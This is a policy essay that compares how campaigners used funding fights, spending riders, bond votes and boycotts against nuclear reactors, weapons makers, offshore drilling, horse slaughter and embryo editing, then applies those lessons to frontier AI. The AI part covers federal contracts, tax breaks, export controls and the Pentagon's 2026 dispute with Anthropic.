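Still, the decline began before many of their victories. By September 1974, four and a half years before Three Mile Island, utilities had already deferred 70 reactors and cancelled nine, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. The accident worsened the decline by stopping new operating licenses for 10 months and forcing design changes to unfinished plants.

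Interest rates also rose for reasons unrelated to protest. The Washington Public Power Supply System, a public body building five reactors in Washington State, paid 5.93 percent on its bonds in February 1977 and 11.77 percent in March 1981, according to Financial History (2022). At the higher rate, a delay of the same length cost about twice as much in interest, so the same lawsuit or hearing could do more financial damage in 1981 than in 1977.

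Weak demand could end a project even when the builder had no trouble borrowing. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility, could raise capital but could not justify finishing at least four reactors because it no longer expected to need the electricity soon. Utilities in states without a ban like New Hampshire's also abandoned unfinished plants.

But falling demand does not explain why nuclear plants fared so much worse than others. Over the same period, utilities cancelled only 39 coal, oil or gas plants. Reactors took longer to build, cost more and faced more rule changes, and opponents made all three problems worse. In 1989, GAO attributed rising costs partly to an outdated licensing process and unexpected actions by state agencies and public interest groups.

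Delay was especially damaging because utilities were also finding they might not need the plants. AI companies whose sales are growing quickly have more reason to wait out a delay and more income to pay for it.

Investors didn't bear the full cost of a cancelled reactor. Regulators usually let a utility recover much of its spending from customers over about 10 years, and the utility could deduct the loss from its taxable income. The Energy Information Administration estimated that in a typical case investors bore 25 to 32 percent of the cost, taxpayers 36 to 46 percent, and customers the rest. But in Oregon, voters passed a measure against charging customers for property that was not providing service, and the state's regulator then refused to let two utilities recover anything from customers for three cancelled reactors.

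### Washington State's vote on nuclear bonds

Campaigners in Washington State came closest to creating a funding vote of their own. The Washington Public Power Supply System had no shareholders and borrowed by selling bonds to private investors. By May 1981 the estimated cost of its five reactors had risen from about $4 billion to $24 billion, according to the federal appeals court ruling in *Continental Illinois National Bank and Trust Company of Chicago v. Washington* (9th Cir. 1983).

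The Don't Bankrupt Washington Committee proposed Initiative 394, which required public agencies to win a popular vote before selling bonds for any large power plant. It also covered plants already under construction if their costs had risen far enough above the original estimate. Voters approved it in November 1981 by 58 to 42 percent, according to Ballotpedia's *Washington Initiative 394, Voter Approval for Energy Project Bonds Measure (1981)*. Under the initiative, as with a yearly appropriation, a project would get no new money unless its supporters won a vote.

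Three banks representing existing bondholders sued, and so did the federal government, whose regional power agency had agreed to pay for three of the reactors in return for their electricity. The Constitution forbids states from passing laws "impairing the Obligation of Contracts". The Supply System had promised to sell enough bonds to finish the plants, and the Ninth Circuit held that voters could not make that promise depend on an election. The Supreme Court dismissed an appeal in April 1983. Washington State could still require a vote on future projects not covered by such promises.

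The judges noted that the state had defended the initiative as a way to control spending and make the agency accountable, not as a health or safety measure. If the state had claimed to be protecting people from radiation, its defense would have conflicted with the rule in the California case that only the federal government could regulate nuclear safety. Opponents had an easier legal path before a utility signed contracts and borrowed money.

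Lenders and falling demand did more to stop the reactors than the initiative did. According to Martorelli (2022), work had already halted on two reactors that the lawsuit did not cover, and in 1983 the Supply System defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds it had sold to build them. It also indefinitely postponed one of the other three, which was 60 percent complete and had cost $2.1 billion, the congressional Office of Technology Assessment reported.

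### Clinch River

The Clinch River breeder reactor in Tennessee was a civilian project too, but it depended on Congress for funding. Its designers wanted to show that a power plant could produce more nuclear fuel than it used. In 1970 the nuclear industry agreed to pay more than half of the estimated $400 million cost, but its share fell to 3 percent as the cost grew into the billions, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Clinch River Nuclear Breeder Reactor*.

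President Carter opposed the reactor, but in the American Presidency Project's *Clinch River Breeder Reactor Statement* he complained that the government was "compelled to spend $15 million per month" on it. In November 1981, the Senate voted 48–46 to keep funding it. In 1982, the House removed the money and the Senate voted 49–48 to restore it.

In the spring of 1982, 15 organizations formed the Taxpayers Coalition Against Clinch River, according to Southern Exposure's *Clinch River Breeder Reactor Bagged* (1984). The wider campaign included the Sierra Club, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader's Congress Watch. Some opponents feared that the reactor's plutonium would help spread nuclear weapons, but the coalition focused on cost because both liberals and conservatives cared about it. Steelworkers sent one senator 12 frozen turkeys with the message "Freeze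 this Turkey". The coalition organized in 30 communities and made the reactor an issue in the 1982 elections.

Congress asked the Energy Department to find more private money. In 1983 the department proposed that investors put up $1 billion, with a government guarantee. The Congressional Budget Office found that this would cost taxpayers more than if the government paid for the whole reactor. On October 26 the Senate voted 56–40 against further funding, with eight senators changing sides since 1982. The House had already voted against the money, so the project ended after the government had spent $1.6 billion.

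Circumstances helped the coalition. Energy demand had fallen and uranium was plentiful, which weakened the case for a reactor that made more fuel. *Perils of Clinch River*, a press article from the time, also repeated a rumor that conservatives wanted to punish the project's main supporter, Senate Republican leader Howard Baker of Tennessee, for backing a tax increase.

Opponents of Clinch River needed only to persuade a majority in one chamber of Congress to keep refusing to fund it, and nobody offered to take over the project without federal money. Seabrook's opponents helped bankrupt its main owner, but another company could buy the assets and run the reactor.

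### Pressure on weapons contractors

Some campaigners tried to influence weapons makers through their investors and customers as well as through Congress. The Presbyterian Historical Society's *The nuclear freeze* reports that in 1982 the General Assembly of the United Presbyterian Church called for divestment from General Electric (GE) and Boeing for perpetuating the nuclear arms race. When a church sells shares, another investor buys them, and the company loses no money directly. GE stayed in nuclear weapons work for another decade.

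The activist group INFACT, which had campaigned against Nestlé's marketing of infant formula, launched a consumer boycott of GE in June 1986. INFACT's director, Kathryn Mulvey, said in Multinational Monitor's *GE Can Be Beat* (2001) that GE was involved in more nuclear weapons systems than any other company. GE was also easier to boycott than a rocket maker such as Thiokol, because customers could buy light bulbs, refrigerators and hospital equipment elsewhere. By January 1989, more than 270,000 people had signed pledges and INFACT estimated that over 3 million were taking part, according to Multinational Monitor's *The Dark Side of GE* (1989).

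INFACT focused especially on medical equipment because a single sale could be worth millions of dollars. It asked doctors and hospitals to buy from other companies, and Mulvey said the group had documented at least $75 million in lost medical sales. INFACT gave a lower figure, over $50 million, in Don't Bank on the Bomb's *Compelling a Corporation to End Its Involvement in Nuclear Weapons Production*. GE's annual revenue had reached about $60 billion by 1992, so even $75 million over the whole boycott was about 0.125 percent of a single year's revenue.

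The damage to its image may have worried GE more. GE denied that the boycott had any effect, but Mulvey said the company gave its sales staff briefing books and trained its telephone operators to answer boycotters. Its chief executive, Jack Welch, also flew to Philadelphia to meet religious orders that supported the campaign, although GE had refused INFACT a meeting.

In November 1992 GE announced it would sell its aerospace business to Martin Marietta for $3.05 billion. INFACT declared victory and ended the boycott when the sale closed the following April. In *The Military Industrial Complex and Corporate Accountability*, written with INFACT's successor organization, Hartung (2024) claims only that the boycott "helped secure" GE's exit.

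GE had strong business reasons to sell its aerospace unit. American defense companies had faced a shrinking market since 1986, according to *Defense Companies*, and the end of the Cold War made their prospects worse. Welch said the deal fitted his policy that each GE business should be first or second in its market, or have a way of getting there. GE had also sold its consumer electronics business in 1987, although no boycott targeted that business. *Aerospace Unit Sale Illustrates GE's Modus Operandi* (Kramer 1992) explained the aerospace sale in these terms and did not mention the boycott.

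Mulvey acknowledged that the end of the Cold War had played a part, but argued that GE's decision to leave showed the boycott's influence, because analysts had expected the company to win a growing share of the smaller market. But GE sold much more than it needed to satisfy INFACT, which suggests that it mainly wanted to get out of a declining industry. Nuclear weapons work brought in about 4 percent of GE's revenue by then, or roughly $2.4 billion a year, while the aerospace business it sold had revenue of more than $6 billion and also made satellites, radar and sonar.

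The sale also moved the business to another weapons contractor, Martin Marietta, instead of closing it, and GE received $1 billion in Martin Marietta stock and two seats on its board. GE's *Military products* states that the company no longer makes nuclear weapons or parts for them. GE still makes engines for military aircraft, and the Campaign Against Arms Trade's *GE*, updated in April 2026, lists it among the world's largest arms companies.

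## Can a spending bill stop an activity that private money pays for?

Congress has blocked several privately financed activities by refusing to fund the federal approvals they required. Oil companies needed a federal lease to drill off California, and slaughterhouses needed a federal inspection to sell horse meat. A spending rider that kept agency staff from issuing leases or carrying out inspections could have much the same effect as a ban.

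### Oil leases offshore

The federal government controls the seabed from about three nautical miles offshore to about 200, and a company must lease a tract before drilling there. From fiscal 1982 to fiscal 2008, riders in the Interior Department's yearly spending laws barred the department from using its money for leasing in listed areas. *Outer Continental Shelf Moratoria on Oil and Gas Development* (Hagerty 2010) reports that the riders also restricted preparatory work and scientific studies, though the details changed from year to year. The first rider covered only the Pacific coast. By 1990 the riders closed 84 million acres, including waters off California, the Atlantic coast, the eastern Gulf of Mexico and Alaska.

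The department planned its lease sales at least five years ahead, but Congress decided each autumn whether to renew the ban, which made it hard for companies to plan. Opponents of drilling welcomed the uncertainty. Companies that already held leases were harder to stop, and some sued the government for damages when the riders disrupted their projects.

The riders were the main obstacle only until 1990. That year President George H. W. Bush issued his own ban on offshore leasing, which President Clinton later extended to 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Outer Continental Shelf*. President George W. Bush lifted the presidential restrictions in July 2008, amid volatile oil prices, and Congress let the riders expire on September 30.

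The department still had to hold a sale before companies could drill. It had proposed one off Virginia, but the Obama administration cancelled it in 2010 after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill.

### Horse-meat inspectors

Slaughterhouses can't legally sell meat for people to eat unless government inspectors have examined the animals. For fiscal 2006, Congress barred the Agriculture Department from using its funds to pay "the salaries or expenses of personnel to inspect horses".

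The three remaining horse slaughterhouses offered to pay for the inspections, and the department set up a program to charge them fees, so they stayed open after the rider took effect. A federal court struck down the fee program in March 2007 because the department had not reviewed its environmental effects. Congress then barred the department from running it, starting in fiscal 2008.

By then state laws had also closed the plants. Two were in Texas, where in January 2007 a federal appeals court upheld a 1949 ban on selling horse meat for human consumption. The third was in Illinois, which passed its own ban that May. GAO's *Horse Welfare* (2011) describes the yearly rider as "effectively prohibiting domestic slaughter", but the rider was not the only cause of the closures.

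Better evidence of the rider's effect came after Congress dropped it in late 2011. Companies in New Mexico, Iowa and Missouri, which had no such bans, applied for inspections, and the department approved some of them in 2013. Lawsuits delayed the plants, and Congress restored the rider in January 2014 before any had opened.

The rider did not save many horses. GAO found that dealers sent nearly 138,000 to Canada and Mexico for slaughter in 2010, about as many as had gone to slaughter before the American plants closed. The horses also traveled farther, often on unregulated trips, according to the American Veterinary Medical Association's *Closing of U.S. horse slaughter plants still reverberates* (2011).

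### Trials of edited embryos

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must receive an application before anyone tests an unapproved drug or biological product on people. Congress has used this requirement to block trials that would start a pregnancy with a genetically edited embryo.

In June 2015, the House proposed a ban on spending money to evaluate human-embryo editing, according to *US Congress Moves to Block Human-Embryo Editing* (Reardon, 2015). President Obama signed a spending law containing the ban on December 18. *The FDA is Prohibited From Going Germline* (Cohen and Adashi, 2016) noted that the ban would expire at the end of the fiscal year unless Congress renewed it. Congress has kept renewing it, and it appears again in the fiscal 2027 bill, according to the FDA Law Blog's *Riders on the Storm Part 1*.

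Simply defunding the FDA's review could have backfired. A trial can normally begin 30 days after the agency receives an application, unless the agency stops it. If no one could review the applications, trials might have gone ahead by default.

The rider closes this gap. It bars staff from using the money even to "acknowledge receipt of a submission" for research that deliberately creates or alters a human embryo to carry a heritable genetic change. The law treats any such application as having "not been received", so the 30 days never start. The Southern Baptists' policy arm reprinted the rider's text in a letter to Congress (ERLC (2023)).

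In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first babies from edited embryos. The next year Sanford Bishop, the Democrat who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for the bill, left the rider out of his draft. According to Scientific American, critics of the rider wanted the FDA to review these requests as it would any other new therapy. Robert Aderholt, the Alabama Republican who had first proposed the rider, said embryo editing still had "too many unknowns".

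Nita Lowey, another Democrat, said the rider amounted to "a blanket denial" regardless of a case's merits, but she and Bishop accepted Aderholt's amendment to restore it. Bishop had come to see the rider as a safeguard until the committees responsible for policy acted, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* (2019). A temporary rider can last for years if Congress doesn't pass a permanent law.

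The ban covers more than gene editing. It has also largely stopped American clinics from offering mitochondrial replacement, which uses a donor's egg to keep a mother from passing on certain inherited diseases. In 2016 a New York fertility doctor announced a birth after carrying out part of the procedure in Mexico.

### Why private embryo research continued

An older rider on embryos has affected private work much less. The Dickey–Wicker amendment, which Congress first enacted in 1996 and has renewed every year, bars spending federal health funds on creating embryos for research or on "research in which a human embryo or embryos are destroyed".

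This rider restricts only federal spending. In 1998 James Thomson's team at the University of Wisconsin used money from the biotechnology company Geron to isolate human embryonic stem cells, which involved destroying embryos. California voters later approved $3 billion in state bonds for stem cell research. In 2017 scientists in Oregon reported editing human embryos in the laboratory without federal money.

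None of these researchers needed a federal permit to work on embryos in a laboratory. If the Oregon team had wanted to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, it would have needed the FDA's permission, even with private money. *CLI Vice Pres. Dr. Prentice on Human Embryo Genetic Manipulation*, from the Charlotte Lozier Institute, an anti-abortion research group, welcomed the FDA rider because it filled this gap in Dickey–Wicker.

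| Rider | Federal step it blocked | What happened to private activity |
|---|---|---|
| Offshore oil | Issuing leases | No new leases in the listed areas |
| Horse slaughter | Inspecting horses | Continued while plants paid fees; later moved abroad |
| Edited embryos | Accepting trial applications | No lawful trials in the United States |
| Dickey–Wicker | None; it barred only federal research money | Continued with private and state money |

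A rider can therefore stop a privately financed activity if the activity is unlawful without federal permission and granting that permission takes paid staff time. As the horse and embryo cases show, the rider can still fail if the company can pay for the staff itself or if the law treats an agency's failure to respond as approval.

Even a well-drafted rider is harder to win than a refusal to fund a missile. Opponents of drilling had to get a clause into the law every year, because without it the Interior Department's ordinary budget would have paid for leasing.

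### Does a frontier model need federal permission?

As of early December 2026, a company doesn't need a federal license, inspection or approval to train a frontier AI model or release it in the United States. Congress therefore can't block either activity by defunding a federal step that the company must complete first.

The nearest thing to a federal licensing requirement for AI models is a voluntary review that President Trump ordered on June 2. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order as printed in the Federal Register, lets developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. It covers models with advanced hacking abilities, and officials set the threshold through a classified process. The order says that nothing in the section on the review authorizes a "mandatory governmental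 licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that Trump would have needed an existing statute or a new law from Congress to create one.

The White House completed the framework for these reviews in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still secret in mid-October. The framework exempts open models, which anyone can download, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*.

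If Congress refused to pay the reviewers, an AI developer could skip the review and release its model, whereas a slaughterhouse without an inspector has to stop selling meat.

For about three weeks in June, the government did require permission for two models. On June 12, the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed an export license before any foreign person, including its foreign employees in the United States, could use its Mythos and Fable models. The company said it couldn't screen out foreign users on short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

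While that letter was in force, a rider that blocked funding for processing the licenses could have kept the models from foreign users. It might have kept them from Americans too, at least until Anthropic found a way to tell American users from foreign ones. But the letter was in force for only three weeks, and Congress rarely passes anything that quickly. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then announced that "a license is no longer required", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The letter also applied only to the export and use of finished models, so Anthropic could have kept training new ones.

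The legal basis for a longer requirement looks weak. Commerce often sends such letters to companies that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called the breadth of this one unprecedented. Mayer Brown noted that the department had long held that using software remotely is not an export, and that a bill to give the department power over remote access was still pending in Congress. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

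Some critics think the government has created a licensing system in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the action against Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer. On June 26 OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a wider release. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that usually favors lighter regulation, also called the program a de facto system of preapproval.

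Both are probably right that companies feel they have to cooperate. But defunding an informal approval process wouldn't stop releases the way defunding horse inspections stopped new slaughterhouses. No statute made OpenAI's release unlawful. The company waited because it wanted to stay on good terms with officials or feared what they might do, and it would have less to fear if those officials lost their budget.

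### Using the power of the purse against regulation

Congress can also use a rider to protect a private activity from regulators. Since December 2014 it has barred the Justice Department from spending money to stop states from carrying out their medical marijuana laws. Marijuana remained illegal under federal law, but in 2016 a federal appeals court held that the department could not use its funds to prosecute people who fully complied with those state laws. A similar rider could bar the Commerce Department from sending another letter like the one to Anthropic.

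Congress can weaken oversight just by underfunding it. Trump's June order makes its duties "subject to the availability of appropriations". In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service noted that it was unclear who would pay for some of them. The Treasury, for example, was supposed to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws but had not specifically requested money for it for fiscal 2027.

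A rider meant to restrain an industry can also weaken regulation by accident. GAO found that the ban on paying horse inspectors made it harder for the Agriculture Department to enforce its rules on transporting horses to slaughter. The department no longer had staff at American plants who could spot injured animals or faulty paperwork. GAO suggested that Congress reconsider the funding ban or consider banning horse slaughter permanently.

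If Congress ever requires a license for frontier AI, the effect of a funding cut would depend on what the law says happens when the licensing office doesn't act. If no one could release a model without a license, cutting the office's staff to zero would block every release. If a company could go ahead unless the office objected within 30 days, as in drug trials, the same cut would let every model through. Campaigners who want a license therefore have reason to care about that clause as much as about the safety standards.

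### Broadband grants and state AI laws

Since 2025, opponents of state AI regulation have tried to use federal money to make states give up their AI laws. In May of that year, the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of these laws for ten years. The Senate was using the reconciliation procedure, which avoids a filibuster but is limited to budget matters, so Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband grants.

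The grants came from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, or BEAD, a $42.45 billion fund that Congress created in 2021 to extend internet service. Cruz's version offered $500 million more to states that agreed to suspend their AI laws. Critics feared that states could lose some of their original grants too.

Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed to shorten the suspension to five years, but she soon withdrew her support. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision. The margin overstates the opposition, because even Cruz voted to remove it once it was clear he had lost.

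That November, Republicans returned to the idea (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They hoped to add it to the annual defense authorization, but Congress left it out.

Trump then acted without Congress. On December 11 he signed the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). It directed the Commerce Department, as far as federal law allowed, to deny leftover BEAD money to states with AI laws that the department considered onerous. This was the money that remained after states had paid for building networks. Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, found the order virtually identical in substance to a draft leaked in November and judged that the draft's legal problems remained.

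Congress controls the terms of federal grants, so an agency can add conditions only if a statute gives it that power. The Senate had just refused to approve this condition. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has challenged every federal attempt to override state AI laws since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

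By August 26, 2026, the federal government had approved the BEAD plans of every state and territory (Quinlan, 2026, *All states and territories secure approvals from NTIA on BEAD final proposals*). That included California and New York, which both have AI safety laws. But approval of a state's plan to build networks doesn't settle whether the state can have the leftover money.

In June 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed overriding state laws directly for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A statute would avoid the dispute over grant conditions, but it would normally need 60 votes in the Senate.

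A grant can pressure a state to stop enforcing its own rules. California had until November 1, 2026, to accept $1.42 billion in BEAD money. According to *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections* (Dayen, 2026), the terms would prevent the state from enforcing its own internet regulations for 14 years. These include net neutrality, which requires internet providers to treat all traffic equally.

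Advocacy groups urged California to turn the money down. The state accepted it but said it would stand by its net neutrality law (Johnson, 2026, *California accepts big broadband money from Trump*). Two days later, *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reported that the federal agency that runs the program was not persuaded. If Washington attached similar terms about AI laws to a grant, a state could still refuse the money and keep its law, but campaigners would have to persuade it to do so.

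## How much public money does frontier AI depend on?

Federal and state governments buy AI services, subsidize chip factories and give data centers tax breaks, so opponents of frontier AI have some public spending to oppose. But no single appropriation pays for the models. The largest forms of support are tax expenditures, which are revenue a government gives up through a deduction, credit or exemption. Most of these continue each year unless lawmakers repeal them.

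### Contracts and research programs

In the summer of 2025 the Defense Department signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. It could pay up to $200 million under each agreement, or $800 million in total, but it might pay much less. When the department announced OpenAI's agreement that June, it committed just under $2 million.

Congress supplies this money through the yearly defense appropriation and could refuse to provide more. The department can also stop buying without asking Congress.

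Civilian agencies paid almost nothing for frontier AI at first. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their products to federal agencies for $1 for a year, and Google charged 47 cents. The companies presumably hoped to charge more once officials relied on the products. Ending a $1 contract could cost a developer future sales but hardly any current revenue.

Federal research programs also give frontier developers little money. In 2024, the National Science Foundation began a pilot of a shared AI research resource that offers computing power to academics. Companies including Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to it. Congress could end the program by refusing to fund it, but university researchers would lose the most. The Energy Department's laboratories buy supercomputers with money from Congress, but these purchases help chipmakers more than model developers.

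### Chips, power and land

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in subsidies for chip factories. Congress appropriated all of it in that one law, in installments through fiscal 2026, so opponents had no yearly vote to contest. TSMC, which makes Nvidia's most advanced chips, won an award of up to $6.6 billion for its factories in Arizona and had received $1.5 billion by the end of 2024. TSMC later raised its planned investment there to $165 billion, and the full award would cover about 4 percent of that.

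The executive branch has a lot of control over such money once Congress has provided it. In August 2025 the Trump administration used $8.9 billion in subsidies already awarded to the chipmaker Intel to buy a stake of about 10 percent in the company, without a vote in Congress.

Chip factories also get a tax credit, which Congress raised in 2025 from 25 to 35 percent of qualifying investment. The credit has no overall cap, but the 2022 act limited it to projects that begin construction by the end of 2026, and Congress kept that deadline when it raised the rate. This favors opponents of the subsidy, because supporters need a new law to extend it.

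The Energy Department lends money for power plants under authority that Congress has already granted. In November 2025 it lent Constellation $1 billion to restart the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island. Microsoft, which runs data centers for AI, has agreed to buy the reactor's electricity for 20 years. Constellation has to repay the loan, so the subsidy is mainly the interest it saves.

In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its sites for data centers and new power plants. Three of them, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River, had produced material for nuclear weapons. Congress paid for those weapons plants, but the department wants private developers to pay for the data centers. The department could refuse to lease them the land, though they could then build elsewhere.

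### Tax breaks

In 2025 Congress permanently allowed companies to deduct the full cost of equipment in the year they start using it. Suppose a profitable company buys $1 billion of AI servers. Under the ordinary schedule it would deduct $200 million in the first year, which would cut its tax bill by $42 million at the 21 percent corporate rate. The full write-off cuts that year's bill by $210 million. The company then has no deductions left for later years, so the extra $168 million works like an interest-free loan that it repays over the next five years.

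The same law restored an immediate deduction for the costs of research done in the United States, including software development. Since 2022 companies had been spreading those costs over five years.

Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation estimated that over ten years the equipment write-off would cost about $363 billion and the research deduction about $141 billion. These totals cover every industry, not just AI. Google and Meta can use the deductions immediately because they have large profits. A developer without taxable profits gains little at first, although it can carry its losses forward.

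Opponents would need a new law to end either deduction, as they would to ban a private activity. But Congress can change taxes through reconciliation, so opponents might need only 51 senators instead of 60. The president could still veto the bill.

State tax breaks are easier for local campaigners to influence. More than 30 states exempt data center equipment from sales tax. Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state, gave up $928 million in tax revenue in fiscal 2023 and about $1.6 billion in fiscal 2025. Its exemption runs until 2035, and the largest investors can keep it until 2050.

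Virginia's legislative auditors estimated in 2019 that 90 percent of the investment that received the state's data center tax exemption would not have come to Virginia without it. That suggests the exemption strongly affects where companies build, but it doesn't show that they would build fewer data centers nationwide if one state repealed it.

| Support | Amount | What the figure measures | Who can end it |
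|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon agreements with four developers | $800 million | Ceiling | The executive, or Congress by refusing more money |
| Chip factory subsidies | $39 billion | Money appropriated in 2022 | Congress, by taking back what remains |
| Chip factory tax credit | 35 percent of investment | Rate, with no overall cap | Lapses for projects begun after 2026 unless Congress extends it |
| Three Mile Island loan | $1 billion | Loan to repay | The executive controls new loans |
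| Data center sites on federal land | Four sites | Access to land | The executive controls new leases |
| Equipment write-off, all industries | $363 billion | Ten-year estimate | Congress, by changing permanent tax law |
| Research deduction, all industries | $141 billion | Ten-year estimate | Congress, by changing permanent tax law |
| Virginia sales tax exemption | $1.6 billion | Revenue given up in fiscal 2025 | The state legislature |

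### Federal contracts as a share of revenue

Anthropic signed its $200 million Pentagon agreement in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The agreement was for two years, so it was worth at most $100 million a year on average. Particle News reported that the company's revenue was running at about $14 billion a year in February 2026, which would make the Pentagon's share about 0.7 percent. At the third-quarter pace of about $17 billion in three months, the share would be about 0.15 percent.

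Anthropic says it gets less than 1 percent of its annual revenue from contracts with government agencies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). One percent of the $33.2 billion it earned in the first nine months of 2026 would be $332 million. Anthropic's figure may leave out some sales through contractors and cloud companies that serve the government.

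If Anthropic lost all its federal contracts, it would still have almost all its revenue and could keep training models. It would lose experience with military and intelligence work, and other customers might wonder why the government had left. Thiokol, by contrast, could not have kept making MX missile stages without the Air Force.

SpaceX, which merged with xAI in 2026, depends more on the government. Deccan Chronicle reported that the company's prospectus described good relations with federal agencies as critical to its business. But in the third quarter Anthropic overtook the US government as SpaceX's largest customer, providing 34.5 percent of its revenue, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*. Anthropic rents computing capacity from SpaceX and can leave the deal from 2027.

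### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon tried to use its position as a customer to change Anthropic's terms of use. The company let the military use Claude but prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). On February 24 he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and demanded that the company accept such a term by February 27.

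Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology immediately, writing "We don't need it, we don't want it", the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* reported.

Hegseth also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. On March 6 the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove the company's products within 180 days. Hegseth went further and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). An ordinary customer can stop buying from a company but usually can't order other firms to do the same.

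Anthropic sued in San Francisco and Washington. In late March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the administration from enforcing the government-wide ban. In April, the D.C. Circuit appeals court declined to suspend the other designation. It described the harm to Anthropic as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to *US court refuses to stay Pentagon’s ‘supply-chain risk’ blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

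MeriTalk reported that the two decisions left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts but free to work with other agencies. Defense contractors could use Claude only outside their Pentagon work. By mid-June the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models and promised never again to rely on one provider, according to Fortune (2026).

Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic in August, striking down one supply chain risk designation and blocking both Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. According to Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026), she concluded that the company's products did not pose a meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation". Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

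The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1 on September 25. The majority rejected the retaliation claim and thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work the military needed. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it on defense work, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026).

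On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. He pointed out that the full court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

Lin's ruling could also limit a future administration more sympathetic to protesters. If it stands, officials can still choose what the government buys, but they can't use a boycott to punish a company for its opinions about AI. They would face less legal risk if they made all suppliers meet the same safety conditions.

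### What happened to Anthropic's revenue

Anthropic grew rapidly after losing the Pentagon's business. Its annualized revenue rose from about $14 billion in February to $47 billion by the start of June, according to Particle News. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic's biggest customers were other companies. Its annualized revenue in the third quarter was nearly five times February's.

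The dispute may still have hurt Anthropic. Reuters reports that the company says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that customers might delay purchases, decide not to buy or demand extra contract protections (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Anthropic had a reason to emphasize its losses because it was suing over them, but it was also gaining customers so quickly that it could have lost billions and still grown.

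A shortage of computing power may also have limited Anthropic's losses. Particle News reported that demand had strained the company's supply, so when one customer left, Anthropic could sell some of the freed capacity to another.

Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, to about 45 percent over three months. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes this mainly to models that compared less well with those of rivals, and also mentions customers' concerns about data retention and a possible summer lull. It reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. The Pentagon agreement's ceiling was about 0.15 percent of that reserve.

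The Commerce Department's export restrictions in June had a more immediate effect than the lost contracts, because they led Anthropic to disable two models for all its customers. In its prospectus, Anthropic listed those restrictions alongside the Pentagon dispute and warned that similar action could happen again, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Commerce was using its regulatory power, which doesn't depend on how much the government buys.

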